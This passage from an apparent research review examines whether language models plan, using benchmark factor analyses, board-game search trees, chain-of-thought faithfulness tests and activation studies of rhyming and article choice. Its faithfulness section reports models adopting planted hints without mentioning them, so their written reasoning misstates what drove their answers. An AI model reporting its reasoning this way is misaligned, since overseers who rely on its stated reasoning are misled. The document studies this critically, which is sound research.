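| Name an action that can never become possible | Putting A on itself | about −1.1 | +3.63 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | A stands on itself | −1.57 | +0.50 |

The impossible facts and actions in the depot examples are trivial to find, but those in the real problems can be hard. In one logistics problem, the correct answer was the action of unloading a plane at a place without an airport. A model using the scratchpad wrongly inferred which places were airports, so it named a flight that was possible from the start.

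Only one of the eight kinds of question, choosing the next action, clearly asks for planning as this report defines it. Giving the effects of an action is state tracking, and finding an illegal step is checking a plan. No question asks for a complete plan. Choosing the next action lies near the middle of both scales, so it is not particularly tied to either ability. The two abilities may be closer to component skills that planners use than to the "Two Distinct Planning Abilities" in the paper's subtitle.

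### One ability or two?

Huang and colleagues compared statistical models with one to four abilities. Adding abilities always allows a closer fit, so they used three measures that account for this. One is the error in predicting answers they had left out of the fitting. The other two, AIC and BIC, add a penalty for each quantity the statistical model estimates. Lower values are better on all three.

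| Statistical model | Prediction error | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two abilities, added | 0.353 | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, product rule | 0.325 | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Four abilities, product rule | 0.319 | 24,773 | 25,632 |

They conclude that there are two abilities and that strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. The comparison with the additive version doesn't support the second part. Their formula gives both abilities equal weight on every question, so only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ matters, and a single ability equal to that sum would make exactly the same predictions. The additive version was bound to do little better than one ability. A fair rival would let each question weight the abilities differently:

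P(correct) = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ belong to the question. A landmark question could then depend mostly on one ability and a question about effects mostly on the other.

The preference for two abilities over one also depends on a doubtful choice in calculating BIC. For *k* estimated quantities and *n* observations,

BIC − AIC = *k*(ln *n* − 2)

The one-ability model has 1,089 parameters, and its BIC and AIC differ by 214.8, which implies that the BIC was calculated with a sample size of *n* = 9. The comparison covers nine language models, but each answered under three conditions, so there were 27 respondents. With *n* = 27, the BIC would clearly favour one ability, at about 22,656 compared with 23,800 for two. Counting every answer as an observation would favour one ability even more.

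Two abilities still do better than one on AIC and prediction error, but the share of left-out answers predicted correctly rose only from 84.7% to 86.1%. Prediction error was lowest with four abilities, and Huang and colleagues chose two partly because the result is easier to interpret. The left-out answers came from the same language models as the rest, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for a new model. The nine models also amount to fewer than nine independent cases, because they come from three families and models in one family share much of their design and training.

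Another possible model has only one ability, but success depends on it more sharply for some questions than for others. If this model predicted the held-out answers as well as the product rule did, there would be little reason to assume a second ability.

### What scale and reasoning changed

Huang and colleagues found that the two abilities responded differently to model size and to reasoning before answering. Operational reasoning rose by 4.34 for each unit of the logarithm of model size, while structural enumeration rose by only 0.07. Compared with answering directly, a chain of thought raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. The scratchpad raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19.

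These estimates come from the statistical model, and the raw scores look less flat. With a chain of thought, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the largest models in the study, correctly named an impossible fact 57% of the time and a landmark 54% of the time, compared with an average of about 29% across models for both. The statistical model can attribute such gains to operational reasoning because, under the product rule, every question requires some of each ability.

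Some questions were also so hard that an ability could improve considerably without raising the scores. Models could name an impossible action only about 3% of the time, and on the structurally hardest quarter of questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 5.5% with a chain of thought and 1.0% with the scratchpad. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that they tested none of the leading commercial models.

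To check what structural enumeration means, the researchers turned the questions into yes/no questions, so the model no longer had to produce the answers. Scores rose most where structural difficulty was high, and the score for impossible actions went from 3% to about 63%. But a model that knew 3% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 51% on the yes/no version. Across the six question types compared, the rank correlation between the gain and structural difficulty is 0.94. It falls to about 0.54 when the expected gain from guessing is subtracted from each type's gain, assuming equal numbers of yes and no answers.

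In a better test, Huang and colleagues used planning software to list every fact that could ever become true, and put the list in the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B's score on impossible facts rose from about 55% to 70%. The model evidently used the content of the list, because irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, a partial list lowered the score to 37%, and a falsified list lowered it by 23 percentage points.

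The other questions with high structural difficulty hardly responded. The landmark score went from 54% to 52%, and the score on impossible actions rose only from 7% to 10%, although for those questions the list gave the possible actions. If all three kinds of question were hard because of one missing ability, supplying its result should have helped with all three. A list of possible facts doesn't directly identify landmarks, which may explain that result, but the impossible actions are harder to explain away. (The researchers did limit the length of the lists, so some may have been incomplete.)

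The model did worse when it had to write a program to enumerate the states. It scored 35% on impossible facts, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. Whenever a program enumerated correctly, the final answer was right, so part of the difficulty may lie in translating the problem into a program.

### Internal activations and stated answers

Huang and colleagues also looked for information in the Qwen models' internal activations that didn't appear in their outputs. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, then compared its predictions with the model's own judgements of the same answers. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the model 50%.

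The probe was right and the model wrong in 32% of cases, which the paper calls externalization failure. If the probe's successes were independent of the model's, this would still happen in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The 32% therefore isn't evidence of a specific failure to put knowledge into words.

The probe was right 88% of the time about the effects of actions, but only about 58% of the time about landmarks and impossible actions. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about effects that the stated judgements did not reflect. The lower accuracy on landmarks and impossible actions fits the view that models lack the structural knowledge, but a simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

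### What the missing tests leave open

ACPBench-Hard contains only questions about planning problems, with no separate tests of arithmetic, retrieval or parsing. The study can therefore test whether scores on planning questions correlate with one another, but not whether they measure something distinct from those skills. To list every possible action, for example, a model must retrieve many facts from the prompt, judge which actions are possible and write out the complete list. A low score could come from a weakness at any of the three.

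The abilities that the analysis finds also depend on the choice of questions. Questions about removing unnecessary steps (−3.17) and about impossible actions (+3.63) lie at the extremes of the structural scale. Without them, or with counting questions added, the same method might find different abilities. Huang and colleagues note that the benchmark's division into tasks may have contributed to their result. They ruled out chance by shuffling the task labels 1,000 times, but this test can only show that the result depends on the labels, not that the labels stand for planning abilities.

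### StepBench and plans for everyday tasks

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported much stronger agreement between planning tasks. The researchers turned each of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of instructions for everyday tasks, into five short tests, and also asked models to write the whole procedure from its title. The table shows how closely each test's ranking of 14 configurations of 12 models matched their ranking on whole plans.

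| Test | What the model does | Rank correlation with valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Puts shuffled steps in order | 0.96 |
| Last step | Picks the final step from four options | 0.95 |
| Incorrect step | Finds a step taken from another procedure | 0.93 |
| Next step | Writes the step that follows | 0.89 |
| Missing step | Picks a step to fill a gap | 0.85 |

A language model judged the plans, because a program can't check instructions for tasks like making cake flour. It looked for any failure serious enough to stop the user from reaching the goal, and its verdict matched the majority of three human judges on 82.5% of a sample. Putting shuffled steps back in order was the hardest of the tests with fixed answers. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, restoring the exact original order in 63.0% of procedures, but in only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Some of its other answers may also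 have been valid, because the order of certain steps doesn't matter.

The correlations with performance on whole plans are high, and they stayed above 0.8 when Rahmani and colleagues kept only one configuration per model or left out GPT-5.6 Sol. But the correlations for reordering steps and for picking a last step are almost equal, so they don't show that ordering steps is a distinct part of planning. If it were, reordering should predict performance on whole plans clearly better. In the published scores, the rankings on reordering and on picking a last step also correlate with each other at about 0.90.

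Knowledge of the procedures could raise scores on every test without any planning. A model that remembers how people make cake flour can order the steps, spot a step that doesn't belong and write the plan. After adjusting for category and length, average scores on 214 procedures published in 2026 were lower than on older ones, by 16.2 percentage points for whole plans and 8.3 points for reordering. Models may have remembered the older articles, but the newer set also differed in other ways, such as having shorter titles.

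### General capability

Models differ in size, training and how much they reason, and these differences affect their performance on almost every task. A large recent model usually beats a small older one at arithmetic, reading and planning, so scores on all three will correlate across models even if the skills have nothing else in common.

The latent factor model in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* expresses the same idea:

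*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a model's benchmark scores, *f* its hidden abilities, *L* a table of how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and *e* the error. If every benchmark depends mainly on one general ability, the scores will all correlate, even if the benchmarks are named after different skills.

With a separate measure of general capability, a researcher can calculate the correlation that remains after allowing for it:

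(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁g × *r*₂g) / √((1 − *r*₁g²)(1 − *r*₂g²))

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two tests, and *r*₁g and *r*₂g are their correlations with general capability. Suppose planning and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.85, and each correlates at 0.9 with general capability. The remaining correlation is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21. Most of the apparent link between planning and arithmetic would come from some models being better at everything.

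Dai and Fan made this kind of adjustment when they compared counting with the length of tasks that models can complete. Rahmani and colleagues did not, and an adjusted result would still be uncertain because they had only 14 configurations, several of them closely related. A correlation of 0.96 between reordering and whole plans could arise entirely from general capability if each correlated with it at about 0.98.

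A high correlation can also hide large exceptions. Two versions of the small model Qwen3 4B found almost the same share of incorrect steps (49.7% and 49.9%) and did about equally well at reordering (38.0% and 35.2%), but the original version wrote valid plans 11.2% of the time and the later one 57.3%. The scoring program counted any answer it couldn't read as a failure, so part of that gap may come from formatting. Counting the unreadable answers in the outputs that Rahmani and colleagues released would show how much.

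## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activations

Scores don't show how a model chose its actions, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence in the reasoning models write before answering and in their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because a model can write out a search that doesn't affect its decision, and its activations can contain information it never uses.

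### Search trees from a board game

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Psychologists had already studied how people plan in this game, and models are less likely to have memorised it than chess. Many commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the analysis covers 9,696 passages of reasoning from the 14 models that reveal all of it.

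GPT-5 converted each passage into a search tree. The first level contains the moves the player considered, the second contains the replies it expected from the opponent, the third contains its own answers to those replies, and so on. Suppose a model considers moves X and Y, and expects the opponent to answer X with either P or Q. The tree then has two branches, one of which splits in two, so its breadth and depth are both two.

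GPT-5 had to leave out any move that the text didn't name. To check its trees, a person drew trees by hand for 140 passages. GPT-5's tree was identical to the hand-drawn one for 75.0% of the passages and had the same depth for 98.6%. Mismatches typically involved a single move.

Much of the text wasn't search. A simple program that picked out every coordinate found 18.1 per passage, but the annotator counted only 6.3 moves under consideration. Many of the other coordinates appeared because the model was parsing the position, or working out where the pieces stood. A long chain of reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily contain much planning.

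Models that searched more won more games. GPT-oss-120B also built larger search trees and won more often on its high reasoning setting than on its medium one. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that search improves play, because only the amount of reasoning changed. But extra reasoning gives a model more chance to read the board correctly, which could account for some of the improvement.

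The models didn't look far ahead. Their average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, with a mean of 1.78, whereas people in earlier research looked four to six moves ahead, with experts looking furthest. When Chen and colleagues used breadth and depth together to predict how often each model won, only breadth had a clear effect (p = 0.0025, compared with 0.82 for depth). However, breadth and depth tended to rise together, and 14 models are too few to separate their effects with confidence.

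Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people also needs caution. Psychologists inferred the human figure from people's choices, whereas the figure for language models is a count of written moves, and a model might consider a reply without writing it down.

### Do the models use their deeper search?

To find out whether the deeper moves affected the models' choices, Chen and colleagues gave each board *s* a score *h*(*s*), based on how central each side's pieces were and how many twos, threes and fours it had. They then compared several rules for choosing a move. The myopic rule scores the board immediately after each candidate move. The full-tree rule starts from the deepest boards in the tree and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the best option. A third rule mixes the two, so that any board with further moves below it in the tree has the value

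*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) × *h*(*s*) + γ × (the best value among the next boards)

where "best" means best for whoever moves next. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule.

Suppose move X leads to a board worth 2, but the opponent's best reply lowers the value to −3. Move Y leads to a board worth 1, and the best reply lowers it to 0. The myopic rule selects X, while the full-tree rule selects Y. The mixed rule switches to Y once γ exceeds 0.25.

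The myopic rule fitted better for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules predicted different moves and one of them was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. In earlier research on people, the rule that used the tree had fitted better.

There is reason to be careful with this result. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula, γ was zero for 10 models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. They describe these weights as small, but 0.44 would be more than enough to change the choice from X to Y.

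The myopic rule can also penalise a move that lets the opponent win next turn. It does this without examining the opponent's reply, because its score includes the opponent's open threes. A model that looked two moves ahead would therefore often choose the same move as one that only recognised open threes.

The full-tree rule may be at a disadvantage because models follow some candidate moves further than others. It therefore compares some boards from after the opponent's reply with others from before it. A reply usually helps the opponent, which can make the moves a model examined most carefully look worse than those it barely mentioned. One of the fitted weights can partly correct for this. Chen and colleagues also tested their method on simulated choices and identified the correct rule for 12 of 13 models, but the simulated players followed one rule exactly, which real models may not do.

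### Cutting paragraphs from the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, labelled each paragraph by its role and the moves it discussed. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the player and had it choose a move straight away. They always deleted the final decision because the player could otherwise repeat it.

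| What the researchers deleted, besides the final decision | How often the move changed in each model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0–2.1% |
| Everything about the largest branch the model had rejected | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the model's own first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping some paragraphs about later moves | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

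The written reasoning clearly affects the choice, since deleting the discussion of the chosen move often led the models to pick a different one. But two of the three models still picked the same move more than 60% of the time, so they could often reach their decision from the board or the rest of the text.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the deeper analysis has almost no causal effect, because restoring it made little difference. The experiment doesn't fully support this. A paragraph that mentions only the first move may state a verdict, such as "this move looks strong", that the model may have reached through the deeper analysis. Restoring the verdict would then restore the choice, even though the choice originally depended on the deeper analysis.

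A stronger test would change the analysis and let the model write its own verdict. In the depot, the researcher could stop a model's reasoning just after it considered putting B onto C, then change "this buries A" to "this leaves A free". If the model then chose that move, it was acting on the consequence it had read. If it still chose to move C to bay 3, it might have ignored the sentence or noticed the mistake.

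Ignoring deeper moves can also be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may discount distant positions because it predicts them unreliably. In four-in-a-row, those predictions also depend on the opponent's moves. The depot has no opponent and its rules determine the result of every move, so a model might rely more on look-ahead there.

In *LinTree*, Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) also treat written reasoning as a search tree, in which the model extends a partial solution, abandons it when it fails and goes back to try something else. They point out another difference from conventional search, which is that a language model can take its whole search so far into account, not just the current position. After finding that one move buries A, it might avoid other moves for the same reason. A rule that scores each branch separately can't represent this effect of one branch on another.

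### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes the computation that led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires faithful reasoning to identify every causally important factor and describe how the factors combined. Valid reasoning can still fail this test. For example, a model might recall the answer to a familiar block-stacking problem, then write a valid argument for it.

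*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the relevant information passes from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the information can also go directly from the prompt to the answer.

A popular way to look for shortcuts is to interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four such tests from earlier work:

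- Early answering: the model answers without its reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Mistakes: the researcher inserts an error, which should affect the answer if the model relies on the reasoning.
- Paraphrasing: the researcher rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning, and the answer should stay the same.
- Filler: the researcher replaces the reasoning with meaningless tokens. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning wasn't needed.

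*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives a precise version of the test with mistakes. Let *e*₁ be the problem and *e*₂ an intermediate result that the researcher can change. The model reasons stepwise if its answer is always

*f*₂(*e*₂)

which depends only on the intermediate result. It skips the step if its answer is always

*f*(*e*₁)

which depends only on the original problem. When nobody has changed *e*₂, both kinds of model give the same correct answer, so reading the reasoning can't tell them apart.

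Suppose a model answering the depot's deadline question writes that three moves take 21 minutes, and the researcher changes this to 28. A model that reasons from the written steps will calculate a finish time of 09:53 and answer "no", while a model that skips the changed step will still answer "yes". A model that notices the error and corrects it will also answer "yes", so the researcher should let the model continue writing and check whether it mentions the correction.

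Many studies have found unfaithful reasoning by planting hints in prompts. For example, a prompt may suggest a wrong answer, and the model may adopt it without mentioning the suggestion. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in one experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. In another experiment, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the experiment used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice test.

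These experiments show that models leave out influences on their answers, but not that models ignore the plans they write down. A model might fail to mention a hint and still depend on its written list of crate positions.

Whether a model relies on its written reasoning probably also depends on the difficulty of the task, as the title of *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* suggests. No model managed Sinha and colleagues' matrix task without writing out its reasoning, so the text must have contributed to the answers. A model may be able to solve a problem with three crates without it. Researchers who study planning through written reasoning should therefore use problems that the model can't solve when it has to answer immediately.

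### Probes, circuits and interventions

Models can also prepare for later words without writing anything about them. To study this, researchers examine activations with three main tools:

- A probe, as in the ACPBench-Hard study, predicts something from activations, such as which word the model will write five words later.
- A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that accounts for a particular output. Researchers often build circuits from features, which are patterns of activation that each correspond, ideally, to one concept.
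- An intervention changes activations while the model is running. Researchers can switch a feature off, amplify it, or replace activations with those from another prompt, then see whether the output changes.

A probe can predict a later word even if the model didn't plan it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

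They also tested an earlier claim of this sort. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Before a model had written anything, probes tried to predict which of the four most common animals it would choose. The best probes had F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. Guessing among four equally common animals would give about 0.25.)

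Hanna and Ameisen then took the activations at the last token of one prompt and copied them to the last token of another, where the model had chosen a different animal. If those activations had determined the choice, the animal should have changed to match. This happened less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change. Because the intervention covered only the last token, it can't rule out a plan stored elsewhere. It does show that the information the probes had found wasn't enough to control the model's choice.

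A simple probe can miss a plan, so failing to decode one is also only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* used probes on models that were writing out their reasoning and found that they had a short planning horizon and mostly moved from one step to the next. This fits the results from four-in-a-row.

### Two criteria for planning inside a network

Much of this research follows a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to the summary in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. Suppressing those features changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it, and the line became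 "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Maar and colleagues also point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one commercial model, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way.

Nainani and colleagues turned the idea into two criteria that researchers can apply to other models:

- Future-Token Encoding: a feature that is active early on promotes a particular later word. To check this, the researcher converts the feature into scores for every word in the vocabulary and sees whether the later word is near the top.
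- Precursor Influence: suppressing the feature changes the next word, changes at least one word between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the output.

A feature must meet both criteria to count as planning. Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature promotes the later word but has an effect only immediately before that word.

Researchers gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria for planning. The circuit for "habit" had one group of features for sounds and another for compulsion (as in "had to grab"). The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model apparently rhymed without preparing for it.

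The results for programming were mixed. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and couldn't classify the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by each pair's second item. It wrote a comma after the list's name, which let it add a sorting rule containing the number 1 (Python counts from 0, so 1 means the second item). When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

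The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planning tasks is about 1%. The model often still planned, but sometimes towards the wrong word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The planning tasks may also just have been harder.

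Precursor Influence is easier to satisfy than it looks because its three conditions aren't independent. If suppressing a feature changes the next word, the rest of the program may change too, and the later word may disappear regardless of what the feature represented. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where the output turned into nonsense, but suppression can also lead the model to write a sensible program that is wrong.

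One of the researchers' own examples raises this doubt. The task was to calculate a tetrahedral number, and they traced a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. Models like Gemma process text from left to right, and at that point the model had apparently processed only "Write a function to find", so a feature there can't contain a plan for that particular formula. Suppressing randomly chosen features as a comparison would show how often a disturbance alone meets the criterion.

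### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen included such a comparison. They define latent planning by two conditions similar to those of Nainani and colleagues. An internal representation must cause the model to produce both a particular later word (forward planning) and earlier words that suit that word (backward planning).

Their simplest tasks involve grammar. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In another task, some dogs leave a group and the model has to write "there is" or "there are" before it gives the number of dogs left. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter version, but only its behaviour.

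They reported results for "a" and "an" separately, which matters because 353 of the 458 examples needed "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would score 77%. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on the "an" examples improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

A small model might fail because it doesn't know the word "accountant" or can't subtract. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by supplying the article or verb and having the model continue. The results for the dog problems were especially clear:

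| Test | Smallest models | 14-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Write "is" when one dog is left | Mostly failed | Perfect |
| Give the number after the correct verb | Perfect | Perfect |
| Give the number after the wrong verb | Perfect or nearly so | Much less accurate |

The small models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so arithmetic can't explain why they chose the wrong verb. The larger model, by contrast, often changed the number to fit the wrong verb once it had read it, so scoring only its arithmetic in that condition would have underestimated its ability.

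This control is among the best in the literature because it tests a component skill on the same material. However, a small model might still write "there are 1 dog" either because it can't anticipate the number or because its grasp of grammar is weak. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that one dog is left and asking it to choose between "is" and "are". If it chose correctly, the original error would come from failing to anticipate the number.

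The interventions support the idea that the models anticipate the word. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off features for the expected word, such as "accountant", the models became worse at writing "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, the model improved. Amplifying random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on examples that needed "a", probably because a model can write the more common article by default.

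The researchers also tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, as a kind of word association, by amplifying the feature while holding all the model's other features fixed. Its effect on "an" became much weaker, which suggests that the feature works mainly through intermediate features that represent the choice of article.

Even the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of these features, though they often chose the wrong article. But in a similar Spanish task, where models had to choose between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60% of the "la" examples right, and the researchers found few planning features. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks, and don't acquire one general mechanism.

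### Rhyming couplets in open models

Writing a rhyming couplet requires looking further ahead than choosing between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In the larger models, features that signal the approaching end of a line cause the network to copy information about the sound of the first line's ending. The model mostly works out the rhyme near the end of the second line, after writing the rest of it.

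To test for planning, the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The rest of the second line changed too, but this alone doesn't show the models chose those words to suit the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model steered towards a new rhyme had changed the earlier words of the line to prepare for it. If it had, the new words should have made the rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both, so the changed wording hadn't prepared for the rhyme. They did find signs of planning over a few words in larger models, such as features for "night" that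 were active before the phrase "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added it at a single token. This changed the rhyme in most models. In one example, it changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

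Maar and colleagues also took the second lines of couplets that models had written, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete the line without seeing the couplet's first line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They describe such planning as universal and say it begins in models with 1 billion parameters.

| Study | Models | Does an early change alter the rhyme? | Do the earlier words prepare for it? |
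|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14 billion parameters | Yes, in larger models | Only over a few words |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Yes, in most | Yes, more than chance |

The studies disagree partly because they use different tests. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote one specific word, while Maar and colleagues accepted any word with the right sound. A model could store "something that rhymes with 'grab it'" without having selected "habit".

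The subject of the poem could also explain some of the positive results. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and the second line may then lead to "light" even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. A better test would use first lines that share a subject but end in different sounds. If the missing word still matched its first line's rhyme more often than chance, the subject couldn't explain the match.

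### Is preparing for a later word planning?

Writing a couplet can be described as classical planning, where the state is the text so far, each action adds a word, and the goal is a sensible line that rhymes. By the classical definition, Gemma's improvised line is as much a plan as Haiku's, regardless of either model's activations.

The activation studies use a stricter standard, in which an early representation of the goal has to influence the steps towards it. This influence is part of goal-directed behaviour, but it doesn't require choosing among sequences of actions by considering where they lead. To write "an" before "accountant", a model needs to anticipate one word and follow one rule of grammar, but it doesn't need to compare alternatives. Haiku comes closer, because it had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the start of the line, but these are two possible endings, and the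 evidence doesn't show that it compared ways of reaching them.

In the depot, a goal-by-goal strategy would also meet the two criteria. Suppose a model moves C out of the way because it intends to put A on B. Its representation of a later move has shaped an earlier one, even though the model will have to take A off again to get B onto C.

### What comparable evidence from event records would look like

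The existing methods would need changes to work on the depot record. Nainani and colleagues classify a case as "can't say" if the later word already appears in the prompt, because the model may be attending to it there. The depot prompt contains A, B, C and bay 3, so almost every correct answer would fall into this category. Researchers would have to look for representations of situations, such as "A has nothing on top of it", rather than of single words.

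They would also have to distinguish between the current state, the goal and the expected result of a move. An intervention on each should have a different effect on the first move, which is normally C to bay 3.

| What the researcher changes in the activations | New first move | What the change would show |
|---|---|---|
| The current state, so that C stands in bay 3 | B onto C | The model uses its record of where the crates are |
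| The goal, so that it becomes C on B | C onto B | The goal influences the first move |
| The expected result of putting B onto C, so that A seems to stay free | B onto C | The model considers where a move leads before choosing it |

Only the last change would be direct evidence of look-ahead. The first would show state tracking, and the second resembles what the couplet studies have found. When changing the expected result, the researcher would need to leave the model's record of the current state intact. The researcher could check this by asking the model which crate is on top in bay 1, and the answer should still be C. Random changes of the same size should rarely produce the predicted move.

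Nainani and colleagues cite two similar studies of networks that play games. One found representations of the best moves up to three turns ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and the other found a Sokoban-playing network's planned box moves in its activations. Each of these networks plays one game on a fixed board, so researchers know what each square and move should look like. A language model has to build its representation of the depot from text, and different models may do this differently.

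Access is another obstacle. Hanna and Ameisen note that open research on circuits is still rare for models with more than 8 billion parameters. Many of the models with the best planning scores are commercial, so outside researchers can't inspect their activations and often can't read their full reasoning.

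## How to design a study that tells the explanations apart

A researcher who can't inspect a model's activations can still separate most of the explanations for a wrong answer by changing one feature of the problem at a time in the prompt. Depot records work well for this because a program can generate as many as the study needs, find the shortest plans by search and check every answer.

### Two goals for one record

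The study mainly compares problems where a goal-by-goal strategy finds the shortest plan with problems where it doesn't. The researcher can create one of each from the original depot record by changing only the goal. For both problems, the model has to give the shortest plan and the time the workers will finish.

| | Goal: A on B on C | Goal: C on A on B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan | C to bay 3, B onto C, A onto B | C to bay 3, A onto B, C onto A |
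| Finishing time | 09:46 | 09:46 |
| Legal three-move sequences that succeed | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Moves a goal-by-goal planner needs | At least 5 | 3 |

When the goal is C on A on B, a goal-by-goal planner makes the same three moves whichever half it starts with. If it starts with A on B, it moves C out of the way, puts A onto B and then puts C onto A. If it starts with C on A, that half is already achieved, but it has to move C off to free A, put A onto B and then put C back.

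The two questions have the same record, plan length and finishing time, so none of these can explain a difference in scores. Plan length is the most important to match, because every extra move is another chance for error. The prompt must ask for the fewest moves, and the scoring program must reject longer plans. Otherwise a planner that works on one goal at a time would get credit for reaching A on B on C in five moves.

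Because Gupta and Nau's simple rule solves both questions, a test of look-ahead also needs problems with several overlapping deadlocks.

Three crates are too few for a full study. Katz and colleagues warn that random generators often produce problems that differ only in the names or order of their objects. With three crates, three bays and a single tower as the goal, only 12 problems differ in structure. With six crates and six bays, there are 4,050.

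The program can sort these problems by running a goal-by-goal solver on each one, taking the parts of the goal in every possible order. The strategy works on a problem if every order gives a shortest plan, and fails if none does. The researcher discards problems where only some orders give one, then pairs the remaining problems that have the same record, the same shortest plan length and, ideally, the same number of shortest plans.

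A study should measure plan length directly, because the number of objects in a problem is not a reliable guide to it. Katz and colleagues describe a Blocksworld test with up to 20 blocks but a limit of 10 actions per plan. Picking up a block and putting it down count as separate actions, so a plan can move at most five blocks, and the larger problems may be no harder than the small ones.

### Four features to vary

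The study varies four features, each with two levels:

| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the numbers | 7 minutes a move, starting at 09:25 | 7 minutes 48 seconds a move, starting at 09:25:37 |
| Irrelevant entries | None | 500 |
| Format of the record | Table | Prose |
| Goal-by-goal strategy | Works | Fails |

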